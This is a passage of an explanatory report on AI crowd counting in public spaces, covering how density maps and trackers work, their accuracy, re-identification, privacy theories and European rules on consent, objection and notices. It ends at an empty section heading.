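# Privacy and civil liberties in AI crowd counting and monitoring of public spaces

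## How does an AI system count a crowd, and what does it record?

Crowd counting means estimating how many people are present in an area or cross a line. Turnstiles give an exact count at a fenced venue. For rallies and marches, the most common technique is Herbert Jacobs' method, in which counters divide the ground into sections, work out the average number of people in a section, and multiply by the number of occupied sections. Organisers and police have often reached very different totals. Cities, police forces and transport operators now use software to count people in camera images, and they often want it to monitor the crowd as well. Crowd monitoring includes counting, but the software also measures density, flow and movement continuously and usually sends alerts to staff.

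Operators often defend these systems as harmless because they count people without naming them. The strength of that defence depends partly on what data the software must keep to produce its counts.

### From camera image to alert

A surveillance camera produces still images, or frames, typically 25 or 30 a second. Counting software passes a frame through a neural network, a program that has learned its task from labelled examples. The best type of network depends on how crowded the scene is.

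Where people stand apart, the software can count them individually with an object detector, which draws a rectangle around each thing it classifies as a person and gives the rectangle a confidence score. The count is the number of rectangles that score above a chosen cut-off. In *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, a test of counting software on video of the Hajj pilgrimage, AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026) lowered one detector's cut-off from 0.25 to 0.10 because the default discarded many correct detections in dense frames. A lower cut-off also lets in more false detections, so someone has to decide how to balance the two kinds of error.

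Detection fails in a packed crowd because a detector needs a mostly visible body, and often only the heads show. The standard alternative is a density map, an image-sized grid of values whose sum over an area is the estimated number of people there.

Making one starts with a lot of manual labour. Annotators go through photographs and put a dot on the centre of every head. Collorone, D'Arrigo and colleagues (2025), in *ANTHROPOS-V*, describe the usual conversion: a grid the size of the photograph gets the value 1 at each dot and 0 everywhere else, and a Gaussian filter then spreads each 1 over the surrounding pixels as a small smooth hill. The values in each hill still add up to 1. With N heads at positions x₁ to x_N, and G standing for the hill, the finished map is

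D(x) = G(x − x₁) + G(x − x₂) + … + G(x − x_N)

Each G sums to 1, so the whole map sums to N, which is the count. During training, the network produces its own map for each photograph, and the training program measures how far this map differs from the annotators' map and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. With enough training, the network can produce a map for a scene that nobody has annotated. The widely used NWPU-Crowd collection holds 5,109 images and 2.13 million dots, according to *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026).

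Where a crowd is dense, the peaks that represent neighbouring people on the density map merge. The map then no longer shows where one person ends and the next begins, but adding up its values still gives the count.

A density map can record quantities other than a head count, depending on what value the annotators put at each dot. Collorone and colleagues used each person's body volume instead of the number 1, and their network learned to estimate the total volume of a crowd from an ordinary colour image, with an average error of 14.43 litres per person on computer-generated test scenes. When they divided each person's volume among several points on the body, the error fell to 6.73 litres. They built the test scenes with the engine of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, because labelling real crowds this way would have meant gathering sensitive information from thousands of people.

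To decide whether to send an alert, the software divides the count by the area. Suppose a camera covers a gate area of 20 square metres, and the operator has marked its outline in the image. If the values inside the outline sum to 110, the density is 110 / 20 = 5.5 people per square metre, and the software sends an alert if the operator has set the alarm at 5. That threshold equals 100 people, so a small counting error can change the result. If the true number were 99, an overestimate of 11 would have produced a false alert. If 110 people were there and the network missed 11 of them, the density would come out at 4.95 and the software would not send an alert.

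Known bias can be partly corrected. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) describes measuring a network's error in known settings, interpolating between those settings, and dividing each new count by the resulting factor. If the network detects only 90% of people at this density, a count of 110 is corrected to about 122, and the density to about 6.1.

Working systems tend to use several thresholds. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) describes a system that ran on 28 fixed cameras and six drones at mass gatherings and used five colour-coded levels, from green to red. At a victory parade, a jump to 8.3 people per square metre set off alerts in four adjoining zones.

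### Counting, following and recognising

The three levels of crowd monitoring are counting people at one moment, measuring movement over time, and recognizing the same person again. They differ greatly in what the system must keep in memory.

A count for one moment needs one frame, or a few neighbouring frames if the software uses them to steady the estimate. The software needs to hold the images for only a fraction of a second, and can then delete them and keep just a time, a place and a number. These numbers cannot be added up over time. If the gate camera records 110 people at six o'clock and 110 at five past, those may be the same 110 people or 220 different ones. *IDTCount* (2026) points out that frame-by-frame counts cannot separate people who return from people who have just arrived.

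To measure movement over time, the software must link frames, but it can do so without following anybody. *DR.VIC* (2022) describes a way of counting line crossings that needs no record of any individual. A network takes a pair of images and estimates two grids, one of density and one of velocity, which are used to calculate the flow across the line. For example, if there are 2 people per square metre walking at 1 metre per second through a gate 3 metres wide, 6 people pass each second.

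More often the software tracks people. It gives each detected body a temporary number and, in every new frame, matches the bodies it finds to the existing numbers by position and often appearance. The result is a track, a list of positions and times. If the software registered a crossing whenever two consecutive positions fell on opposite sides of the line, it would count a person standing on the line many times, because the recorded positions jitter. *Benchmarking high-fidelity pedestrian tracking systems for research, real-time monitoring and crowd control* (2021) avoids this by comparing positions one second apart, at 30 samples a second, and registering a crossing only when most pairs straddle the line. A public market system in *A Case Study in Responsible AI-Assisted Video Solutions* (2026) uses two marked zones and counts an entry when a track runs from one to the other. It discards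 any crossing that takes more than 10 seconds. Counting crossings therefore requires keeping positions for only seconds.

Counting distinct people over a longer period is harder, and Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Crowded Video Individual Counting Informed by Social Grouping and Spatial-Temporal Displacement Priors*, do it with surprisingly little. Working with 80 surveillance videos from 15 Wuhan metro stations, they count everyone in the first frame and then add the new arrivals in each later one:

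N_total = N₀ + (arrivals in frame 1) + (arrivals in frame 2) + …

To find the arrivals, the software cuts out a small picture of each person and converts it into a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises appearance. It compares these with the descriptors from the previous frame, two or three seconds earlier, and counts anyone without a match as a new arrival. The method lets a person match a neighbour from the same group, because the total is still correct. On SenseCrowd, an existing collection of 634 videos, an earlier version of the method had a weighted error of 11.1%.

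Because the system compares each frame only with the one before it, it counts a person again if they walk out of view and return. To avoid this, it must recognise that a person seen now is the same one seen earlier or by another camera, whether or not it knows their name. Technical papers call this re-identification. *Consistent Identity Association for Open-Vocabulary Counting in Videos* (2026) mentions a counting method, CGNet, that keeps a separate template for each person for this purpose. To recognise people who come back after an hour, a system must keep the template of everyone who passes for that long, not just the templates of those who return. To recognise people across cameras, it must also share templates between the cameras.

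Following a person overlaps with recognising them. Trackers already compare appearance from one frame to the next, and Lu and colleagues list re-identification as one of a tracker's tasks. Much of the difference lies in how long the system keeps the appearance descriptors and how widely it shares them. An operator can change these settings without anyone in the street noticing.

Tracking also works less well than demonstrations suggest. For *IndoorCrowd*, Nae, Moldoveanu and colleagues (2026) filmed four indoor spaces on a university campus. In the busiest, an atrium with about 12 people in view, one automatic tracker produced 507 identities, while human reviewers found 260. The tracker repeatedly lost people and gave them new identities, and it also followed things that were not people.

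### What stays on disk

These are minimum requirements. The operator decides how long to store each kind of data, which can include the original video, image crops, descriptors, tracks, counts and alert logs.

A system that only counts people can keep very little data. With edge processing, a computer in or beside the camera analyses the images and sends on only the results. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 counting models on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer suited to this, and energy use ranged from 0.20 to 184 joules per image, depending on the configuration. Halving the models' numerical precision, a common way to fit them onto small hardware, changed the typical error by about 0.05%. So there is no general technical reason to send video elsewhere for counting.

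Deployed systems may keep far more data than they need to count people. The records from the Drishti deployments include camera video, drone footage, density logs, alert records, logs from a chatbot that took incident reports, and facial recognition matches. A visitor could not tell by looking at a camera which of these records it helped produce.

Two terms in European law apply to such records. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Biometric data comes from the technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits, though the EU's data protection and AI laws each define it differently.

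### How accurate are the counts?

Researchers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between the estimated and true counts across images, ignoring whether each estimate was too high or too low. Hasan and Peng retrained their 26 models and tested them on four standard photo collections. Each percentage here is the lowest error divided by the average crowd size, which is a rough guide and not the average percentage error per image.

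| Test collection | Average people per image | Lowest error | Highest error | Lowest error as share of average crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A (dense gatherings) | 433 | 52.4 | 99.4 | 12% |
| ShanghaiTech B (street scenes) | 124 | 6.3 | 18.3 | 5% |
| UCF-QNRF (crowds from the web) | 719 | 76.9 | 177.8 | 11% |
| JHU-Crowd++ (mixed, including bad weather) | 326 | 54.4 | 137.0 | 17% |

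Other recent results are similar. *CrowdCue* (Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of about 48 on ShanghaiTech A for the best 2025 models. *DCA-MoE* (2026) reports an error of 32.2 on the validation images of NWPU-Crowd. Its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, is 75.9 on the same images, so its counts must be badly wrong for a minority of them.

An error of 5 to 17% is small enough to distinguish a busy square from a dangerous one, but too large to distinguish 4.9 people per square metre from 5.1, even if the dashboard displays density to one decimal place.

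These are also favourable conditions, because each model was trained on photographs from the same collection used to test it. *Parameter-Efficient Domain Adaption for CSI Crowd-Counting via Self-Supervised Learning with Adapter Modules* (2026) notes that a leading model's error can rise by 200 to 300% when it moves from ShanghaiTech to UCF-QNRF. Some of that increase comes from the larger crowds in UCF-QNRF. The rest comes from unfamiliar camera angles, lighting and backgrounds, which a model also encounters when it is used with a newly installed camera.

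AlYabis and colleagues tested three models on 167 frames from nine Hajj videos and found large errors in dense crowds. None of the models had been trained on Hajj footage. With the most crowded video excluded, a model that traces and counts body outlines had the lowest average error, 70 people per frame, but its error was 308 on frames with 300 to 1,000 people. On those frames, a model that marks head positions was the most accurate, with an error of 115, though it was the least accurate on emptier frames. The most crowded video had about 1,700 people in view. The outline model and the third model, which marks people with rectangles, missed almost all of them, and the head-marking model was off by 392.

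In the same paper, the outline counter's number fell as the crowd grew, with a correlation of −0.89, because neighbouring pilgrims in near-identical white garments merged into single outlines. An alarm based on that number would stop sounding as a crush built up. The test also had a weakness. The annotators left out anyone heavily hidden, so some of the people that the head-marking model "over-counted" may well have been there, but this does not account for the other two models' poor results.

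### What makes the count wrong

Occlusion (people hiding one another) is the obvious cause, and it depends on the camera's position as much as on the crowd. Nae and colleagues found the most overlap in a corridor filmed from ground level, where 38% of people overlapped even though only about five were in view. In the atrium, with more than twice as many people, 27.5% overlapped. A high camera reduces overlap but makes distant heads very small in the image.

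Hasan and Peng tested how image quality affects crowd counts by applying 23 simulated defects to 2,432 test photographs. Blur in the distance increased the error most, by 99% on average. Overexposed highlights added 86%, haze 84%, and random sensor noise, which is typical of night images, 82%. Shadows added only 11.5%. *Foggy Crowd Counting* (2025) also found that most existing methods perform much worse in haze. Hasan and Peng tested each defect alone, but a real camera on a wet night has several at once, so its errors could well be larger than these figures.

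In the four models that output head positions, the defects mostly caused the models to miss people and seldom to detect people who weren't there. Missing people is the worse error for a safety alarm, because poor visibility will tend to suppress alerts. Field deployments introduce further errors.

### General models that can count

Each of the systems described so far does one job. General vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can now count people too. They are attractive because the same model can also describe the scene and answer other questions about the people in it.

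*UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI models on images. GPT-5-mini had the lowest overall error. It was off by an average of 2.1 for images with up to 10 items, 10 for those with 11 to 100, and 155 for those with more. Most of the images showed objects, and only 150 showed dense crowds. For crowds, *CountGD++* (2025) measured an error of 517 for a version of Gemini 2.5 on ShanghaiTech A. Images in that dataset contain an average of 433 people, so answering zero every time would have given a lower error.

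Those are 2025 models, and their successors are generally much stronger. But the weakness persisted in July 2026, when Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) tested more than 20 leading models in *HoloCount* and found that they still performed markedly worse in adverse scenes, which include dense crowds and heavy occlusion.

Training greatly improves a general model's counts. Farazi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, on crowd photographs, which reduced its error on ShanghaiTech A to 70, about the level of a specialised network from 2018. They then gave it a second image showing a specialised counter's estimate in digits. Across four collections, the combination had an error of 62.7, compared with 81.6 for the general model alone and 84.5 for the specialised counter alone. However, the general model relied on this estimate, and its error rose to 939 when the researchers printed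 a number ten times too high.

### Counting without an ordinary camera

Other sensors can also count people. Thermal cameras detect body heat, so they work in the dark. Depth sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record shapes instead of a picture. *Benchmark data and method for real-time people counting in cluttered scenes* (2018) uses depth sensors to count people passing through an area such as a doorway. Wi-Fi systems can estimate a count from how bodies disturb the radio signal between a transmitter and a receiver.

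Pallaprolu, Hurst and Mostofi (2025), in *mmFlux*, used a single off-the-shelf radar board to map how a crowd flowed, split and merged, without tracking individuals from end to end. They consider Wi-Fi and Bluetooth too coarse for this, and they note that radar copes better than cameras with rain, fog and poor light. They also call radio sensing naturally privacy-preserving. Their 21 experiments involved at most 20 people, far fewer than a packed station holds.

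## Does counting affect privacy if nobody is identified?

A railway station might use cameras and software to count passengers at its gates and platforms, so that staff can close the gates for a few minutes when a platform gets too full. If the system deletes each image within a second and keeps only the counts, passengers lose very little privacy. The harder problems come from systems that keep more than the counts, and from what operators can do to a crowd without knowing who is in it.

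### The case that it does not

Everyone on a platform can already see everyone else. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, describes a "knock-down" objection to privacy in public based on this kind of visibility, though she opposes it. Her example is someone who strolls downtown in a red sweater. On this argument, the wearer has shown the sweater to everybody there and cannot expect them to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it. Forcing them to would restrict their freedom to look and talk. The information is also trivial, so even a weak reason for using it outweighs the wearer's wish to keep it private.

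American courts have often reasoned this way. *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2015) discusses *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements.

A count on its own seems relatively safe for privacy. The number of passengers on a platform would stay the same if each were replaced by a stranger, so it cannot describe any of them in particular. Stewards count people at gates with hand-held clickers, and few people would call that surveillance.

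Counts can still reveal what one person did when the numbers are small. Suppose a village station records one passenger at 5:10 every weekday morning, and none last Tuesday. A neighbour who knows who that passenger is can infer that he stayed at home that day. The operator can mostly fix this by withholding very low counts.

### Stewards, guards and software

The comparison with the steward is limited because a clicker can only count, while a camera has to capture faces, clothes and companions to produce the same number. The software settings determine whether any of that information is kept. Passengers can also see the steward and what he is doing, which is harder with a camera.

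Counting may well intrude less than a guard watching screens. The guard can recognise a neighbour, zoom in on someone whose looks he likes or distrusts, and talk about it after work. Counting software that deletes every frame does none of this. If a station replaced its guards' live video with counts, and showed video only during an alert, its passengers would gain privacy.

That gain depends on guards no longer watching the camera feeds. If they still watch, counting adds to the surveillance instead of replacing it.

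The software also covers much more ground than a guard can. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) (Stanley, 2019), cites Justice Department experts who warned that most people's attention falls well below acceptable levels after 20 minutes of watching monitors. Suppose a station has 60 cameras and two guards, each able to follow four screens. The guards can watch at most eight feeds at once, while the software analyses all 60 all night. It picks up much less about each passenger than an attentive guard would, but it doesn't miss whole platforms. The guard is still the greater intrusion if the software extracts only a count, but the wider coverage starts to matter a great deal if it extracts tracks or descriptions of people.

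### Obscurity

The ACLU report starts from the idea that guards' inattention used to protect people. Stanley observed that filming people had become cheap while watching the film remained expensive, so what people did on camera stayed "practically obscure". Software removes the expense of watching. He predicted a society in which authorities constantly evaluate everyone's public behaviour, and he compared the change to water freezing, where a few degrees make a difference in kind. He accepted that some uses are beneficial, such as helping lifeguards at swimming pools.

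Hartzog and Selinger had already built a theory around this idea. They define obscurity as the protection that information has when it is hard to find or understand. Their main premise is that people give up on a search when it takes more effort than they think it is worth, so obscurity stops most snoopers but never all of them. They trace the legal idea to a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court declined to make the federal government release its compiled criminal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone could look up much of the same information in courthouse files, but the Court thought the difficulty of doing so protected a real privacy interest.

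Nissenbaum's 1998 article cites a detective novel in which a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park at the time. Asked for witnesses, he answers "Hundreds", but he has no alibi because none of them noticed him. She remarks that with modern records he would have an alibi.

The same test for the station is whether its system could give a passenger an alibi. A bare count could not, because it would be the same if someone else had stood in his place. A track shows that someone crossed the hall at 8:14 but not who. If the station also keeps appearance templates and shares them between cameras, an investigator with a photograph may be able to reconstruct his whole visit. The count is acceptable under the obscurity argument, but the searchable archive is not. Unnamed tracks fall in between, and they become riskier as they cover more time and link more places.

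Obscurity has drawbacks, because the archive that exposes a passenger could also help staff find a lost child. Hartzog and Selinger want government surveillance to be possible but difficult, with legal hurdles such as warrants or technical ones such as encryption. The worry with a counting system is that little difficulty remains once the cameras and computers are in place. Stanley wrote in 2019 that computers still struggled to match a pedestrian across cameras. Counting methods like that of Lu and colleagues already match people within one camera's view, so an operator who uses one has less left to build to track people across cameras.

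*People Counting Cameras*, a short page written by the Dutch organisation ALLAI during the COVID-19 pandemic, later applied the concern to simpler systems, such as counters in shops, schools and public spaces. Its most useful point is that how intrusive a counter is depends on added features, such as face recognition or gender detection. It also asserts, without offering evidence, that counting in public unavoidably has a chilling effect, meaning that people refrain from lawful conduct because they think someone is watching.

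In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog (2024) proposes a theory of how surveillance comes to seem normal. Counting cameras could plausibly contribute to this, because they are hard to object to and accustom people to cameras that analyse what they film. But this is a prediction about how operators and the public will behave, and it doesn't show that a count is harmful in itself.

### Contextual integrity

The obscurity argument does not settle who may receive the count. That question is central to contextual integrity, the theory of privacy that Nissenbaum later developed. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a 2025 critique, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

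*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so information can pass between people without any loss of privacy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as health care or education. A norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"), such as "with consent" or "in confidence". The norms can themselves be criticized on the basis of people's interests, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

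Applied to the station, the theory separates cases that all produce the same number:

| | Steward with a clicker | Camera count for station staff | Camera count sent to police to gauge a march |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Passengers | Passengers | People on their way to a march |
| Sender | Steward | Counting system | Station operator |
| Recipient | Station manager | Control room | Police |
| Information | Number at the gate | Number and density on the platform | Likely turnout |
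| Terms | Passengers can see who is counting | Passengers cannot see who is watching | Passengers do not know about the transfer |

The main difference between a camera and a steward is that people can see the steward watching them but cannot see who is behind the camera. Nissenbaum treats this loss of reciprocity as a real change, even in a public place. The operator therefore has to justify the camera, and here it probably can, because passengers want to avoid a crush and a station exists to get them onto trains safely.

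Sending the count to police to measure support for a march is much harder to defend. It doesn't help people travel, it involves political freedom, and it could make people avoid the station, so it would be wrong under the theory. The operator could probably still send the same count to the same police force under the theory if officers were trying to relieve a dangerous crush at the exit.

Nissenbaum took a harsher view in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which argued that public surveillance violates a right to privacy and amounts to injustice and even tyranny. Her 2019 account favors existing norms by default but accepts a new practice if its merits justify it. This makes the theory more useful for judging a counting system, but it also makes the results less certain, since people may disagree about a station's norms. Nissenbaum acknowledges a related objection, that norms may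 have become settled because they suit the powerful.

Counting is difficult for Nissenbaum's theory because the theory governs personal information, and a total is not about any one person. Nissenbaum also concedes that it struggles with "data primitives", raw signals that mean nothing to people until someone interprets them. Her example is a dent in wet sand, which an observer may recognise as a footprint, then as a man's, and finally as an escaped prisoner's. Similarly, people have no norms about a value of 0.03 in one cell of a density map, but the cells add up to a headcount, and a month of headcounts at the exit beside a mosque gives a fair idea of how many people attend Friday prayers.

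### Capture and use

Nissenbaum argues that each product of the data should be judged separately, because harmless data can yield a harmful product. She compares this to fertiliser, which farmers can buy for their fields but terrorists have made into bombs. For a counting system, this means that permission to capture images does not by itself permit every use of the count. The operator may also have captured more than a harmless use of the count can justify.

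Crowd counting can raise concerns through how the totals are used or through what data is captured and stored. Northgate, a hypothetical station, deletes every image within a second but sends hourly totals to the police whenever there is a demonstration. Better edge processing would not fix this, because the images never leave the camera. Southgate, another hypothetical station, uses its totals only to manage platforms but stores the video and everyone's tracks for a month. A promise to use the totals only for safety would leave that archive in place. Whether Northgate's one second of analysis already counts as processing personal data is a separate, legal question.

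The five elements of Nissenbaum's theory describe how information moves, not how it is used. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add use, and she writes that he has increasingly persuaded her. One reason is that a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, even where rules restrict transfers between the two. A company that bought Southgate, for example, could have the archive without anyone sending it.

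### Group privacy

Northgate's totals could hurt people without identifying any of them. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot argue in *Group Privacy* (2017) that privacy theory has paid too little attention to this kind of harm. They reason that modern data analysis usually aims at categories of people, that authorities and companies then act on those categories, and that the members can suffer even if nobody knows their names. In *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, Floridi compares the ordinary person to a tank that an enemy attacks because it is part of a column.

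Taylor and her co-editors argue in *Group Privacy* that even a group as fluid as a crowd can have privacy, because the analyst creates the group by choosing a property. The passengers on a bus change at every stop, but an analyst looking for children who need an escort will find a different group among them than one looking for pensioners who qualify for a discount. On this view, choosing what to look for can already infringe the group's privacy, even if its members don't know they belong to it.

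The book describes a 2014 project, similar to crowd counting, that tracked people moving into the centre of a European capital using cameras with facial recognition, Wi-Fi counters and phone location data. It recorded which shops people visited, where they paused, and whether they were travelling as families, tours or individuals. According to Taylor, urban authorities running such projects saw a privacy risk in following one person for days but regarded group-level findings as less sensitive. She notes that those findings could help the authorities predict crowding, but could also interest advertisers and police. Because the project collected far more than a headcount, it is better evidence about detailed movement data than about a simple count of people on a platform.

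Nathaniel Raymond's chapter in the same book gives a hypothetical example of how a bare total could do harm. A UN agency publishes a map showing which camps for displaced people have grown fastest. An aid group separately writes online that it is helping former child soldiers at the camp with the largest influx, without naming the camp. Neither publication names any person, and each looks safe by itself, but an armed group combines them to find the camp and abducts the children.

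By this argument, counting people at the station is acceptable when it brings extra trains and wrong when it helps someone target a community. If officials used the Friday totals to decide where to stop and question worshippers, they would harm people for being Muslim without knowing anyone's name. The operator also has to consider that others could combine its figures with other data, which makes publishing detailed counts riskier than showing them to platform staff.

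It is less clear that the crowd itself has a right. *Big Data and Large Numbers of People* describes group privacy as a right that belongs to the group rather than to its individual members, and compares it to a nation's right of self-determination. Unlike a nation, the 8:15 crowd has no institutions that can speak for it. Taylor and colleagues note that the European Court of Human Rights does not accept complaints from groups. It seems simpler to require the operator not to use or release counts in ways that foreseeably harm the people they cover. Some of these harms, such as singling out worshippers, are better described as discrimination than as a loss of privacy, which changes which law applies but leaves the people affected no better off.

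### Power

Nissenbaum's point about reciprocity leads to a broader argument that anyone who can watch people and act on what they see has power over them, and that this power is acceptable only if those people can find out how it works and challenge it. Software on cameras makes that difficult, because passengers cannot see who is watching or what triggers a response. Hartzog and Selinger quote Nissenbaum as writing that widespread violations of privacy norms call for a political response when they are driven by self-interest and the parties are radically unequal. Stanley was worried about the same imbalance when he wrote about software that could flag someone as suspicious and lead the police to question them.

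Suppose the station closes its gates at 5 people per square metre and a passenger misses her train. She cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision, whether the count was right, or whether the operator lowered the threshold that day because of a march. ALLAI notes that outsiders do not know whether some counting systems collect more than they need. Under this argument, secret thresholds and undisclosed recipients are wrong even if the count is perfectly anonymous, but counting is acceptable if the operator publishes its rules for closing the gates, names everyone who receives the data, and lets an independent inspector check the software.

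One reply is that supervisors in back rooms closed station gates long before there was counting software, and passengers could not question them either. A written threshold could even be an improvement, because an inspector can compare it with the log of closures, which is hard to do with a supervisor's hunch. But passengers benefit only if the operator discloses the threshold and keeps an accurate log.

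Another reply, that this complaint is about accountability and has little to do with privacy, is partly right, because the complaint would apply equally to a gate that closed at random. But the operator usually defends the system by saying that it identifies nobody, which gives the passenger no way to find out why the gate closed.

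## Can people agree to be counted, or refuse?

A passenger who enters a station with crowd-counting cameras has probably not agreed to be counted. She may have missed the sign, or read it and gone in because she had to get to work. European law treats neither as consent, so operators rarely rely on consent to count people. They use other legal grounds, which give her a right to object, but a camera that counts everyone can't easily leave her out.

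### Why consent fails in a station

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR, applied these conditions in its guidelines on video devices. It concluded that consent can justify systematic monitoring only in exceptional cases.

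The cameras film an unknown number of people at once, so the operator can hardly prove that each of them knew what the software did and agreed beforehand. A sign doesn't solve this, because the EDPB does not normally accept walking into a marked area as a clear act of agreement.

Passengers also lack a real choice. The EDPB says consent will often be invalid when a sports club wants to film a whole team in training, because an athlete may agree only to avoid letting down teammates. A commuter who can refuse only by giving up her route to work is surely under more pressure than the athlete.

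Withdrawing consent is no easier than giving it. If someone changes their mind on the platform, the software has to stop analysing them but not the people around them, and the operator has to be able to prove that it stopped.

Operators therefore usually claim a legitimate interest or a public task. The EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) lists these as the two most likely grounds for video surveillance. Both require the filming to be necessary but don't require anyone's agreement.

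### The right to object

Under either ground, a person can object at any time for reasons related to her situation. The operator must then stop processing her data unless it has compelling reasons that override her interests.

The EDPB therefore concludes that, without such reasons, an operator may monitor an area where people could be identified only if it can either stop the camera's processing immediately on request or control entry so closely that it can get each person's approval first. The second option is not available in places that citizens have a right to enter, such as streets. Under the first, one objector could stop the count for a whole platform at rush hour.

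To leave out only a passenger who objects, the software would have to pick her out of the crowd, which a simple count never does. If it used her face or general appearance, the operator would have to store a template of her for as long as her objection lasted. The software would also have to make a template of every other passenger, at least briefly, to check whether it matched hers.

The EDPB gives the example of a hotel that wants to use facial recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the system has to scan every guest to find them, so the hotel needs consent from all the guests. A station with a face-based opt-out list would have the same problem. It would have to scan everybody to respect a few objections, and the scan would be more intrusive than the count.

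Wi-Fi counting already has an opt-out of this kind. Mondaq's *CNIL details rules on audience and traffic measuring in publicly accessible areas* describes the French data protection authority's rules for measuring footfall from phones. People can object by entering their phone's MAC address, which identifies the device on a network, on a website or app. They can also join a special Wi-Fi network that collects the address automatically. The operator must then delete its data on that address and collect no more, so it presumably has to keep a list of addresses to ignore. That list adds little to the data held by a system that already collects addresses. But a camera that counts heads and deletes each frame has no such identifier, so its operator would have to create one to offer the same opt-out.

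Some ways of opting out don't require people to identify themselves. Companies proposed that objectors make a particular gesture or wear distinctive clothing, but the CNIL considered this an excessive burden, according to IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*. That seems right, since people who want to go unnoticed would have to draw attention to themselves.

A separate route is better, because it requires no extra data. The Paris transport operator RATP offered one when it tested software that measured crowding on a metro platform. But its *Observations relatives à la consultation publique de la CNIL* (2022) warned that objections would be hard to manage if RATP used such systems widely. AGORA (2023), a working group that also wrote to the CNIL, reported that many operators cannot provide an alternative route at all, which is a limitation of their buildings rather than the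 software.

However, no opt-out solves the safety problem, because people who refuse to be counted still take up space. Leaving them out has the same effect as failing to detect them: the software underestimates the crowd's density and may not send an alert.

*EDPB Guidelines on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, suggests judging objections separately for each use of a video. A person's objection might fail against security recording but succeed against later analysis of the same video, such as measuring customer flow. An operator then couldn't use a good safety reason to justify every other use, but would still have to find the objector in the video.

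### What the French regulator decided

The CNIL published its position on "augmented" cameras, which use software to analyse their images, in July 2022. It restated the rules in its *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024). It found that in most cases these cameras cannot honour an objection, either because they capture everyone who passes or because objections would defeat their purpose.

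The CNIL says operators can generally refuse objections only if a law or regulation removes the right to object, explains why, and sets safeguards. The main exception is for statistics, where an operator can exclude objections if they would make the figures unreliable, or if every workable way of opting out would be more intrusive than the counting (the opt-out paradox).

To qualify, the results must be anonymous totals, and the system must not serve an immediate operational decision. RATP disputed the second condition during the consultation on the draft. It wanted to count passengers through the windows of a departing train and show people at the next station which carriages had room. The draft called for a delay between counting and using the result, and for any measure to affect a different group of people. RATP replied that metro passengers move on within minutes, so the people who saw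 the figures would be different from those counted. According to ActuIA, the final position allows this kind of display without a special law.

Safety alerts do not qualify. After working with RATP on sensors that measure distance and usually do not show recognisable faces, the CNIL (2025) explained that a system's purpose is no longer purely statistical if it calls staff to an overcrowded area or blocks access to a full platform.

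Somewhat oddly, an operator can count passengers without offering an opt-out when it uses the count to direct them to emptier carriages, but it generally needs a special legal text to use the same count to prevent a crush. A reasonable argument for the stricter requirement is that staff who respond to an alert act on the people the camera has just filmed, and it is better to weigh that in a public rule than to leave it to the operator. But RATP complained that it could not realistically obtain a specific text for every new system or trial.

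The CNIL now accepts that a public authority can itself adopt an act removing the right to refuse within its own areas of responsibility, though not for policing. This makes useful systems easier to introduce, but it also means that a council that wants the cameras may be able to remove people's right to refuse them.

The CNIL still gives weight to the lack of an opt-out. According to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025), it rejected cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops in July 2025, partly because customers had to submit to facial analysis to buy anything and could not effectively object. Crowd counting need not analyse faces, so its operators have a stronger case.

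### What people are told

If people cannot refuse, they should at least know they are being counted. The EDPB recommends a sign at about eye level, placed before the monitored area, that states who is filming, why, what rights people have and where to find a fuller notice, which can be on a website or at an information desk. The sign should also mention anything that might surprise people.

A sign that mentions only video surveillance is not enough for a counting system. The CNIL wants operators to state that software analyses the images and to explain what it does. The EDPB's sample sign has spaces for the purpose, the operator and the most important effects, but none specifically for automated analysis, so an operator who copies it could easily fail to mention the software.

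Fast deletion makes the notice more important. The CNIL's *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020 portant avis* (2020) concerned a draft decree that let transport operators use cameras to measure how many passengers wore masks. The draft removed the right to object, and the CNIL wanted the notice to tell passengers so. The CNIL also pointed out that operators would delete the images too quickly to honour requests for access, correction or erasure. A passenger loses little when she cannot access a deleted picture, but she also cannot check that the operator deleted it.

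Notices have varied a lot in practice. French local authorities must put up permanent, visible signs and publish more information elsewhere, such as on the town hall's website, according to a CNIL guide (2024). In *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, the CNIL told the public that the software for the cameras used around the Paris Olympics did not use facial recognition and that recordings of alerts were kept for a year. In Japan, researchers who put 11 cameras on streetlight poles sent a notice to all 2,218 households in the area, according to *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026). A letter probably reaches residents better than a sign does, but it misses visitors.

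Few studies seem to have tested whether passers-by notice these messages or understand that software is counting them. An operator could find out cheaply by stopping a few hundred people who have just passed the sign and asking them what the cameras do.

### Do people accept it?

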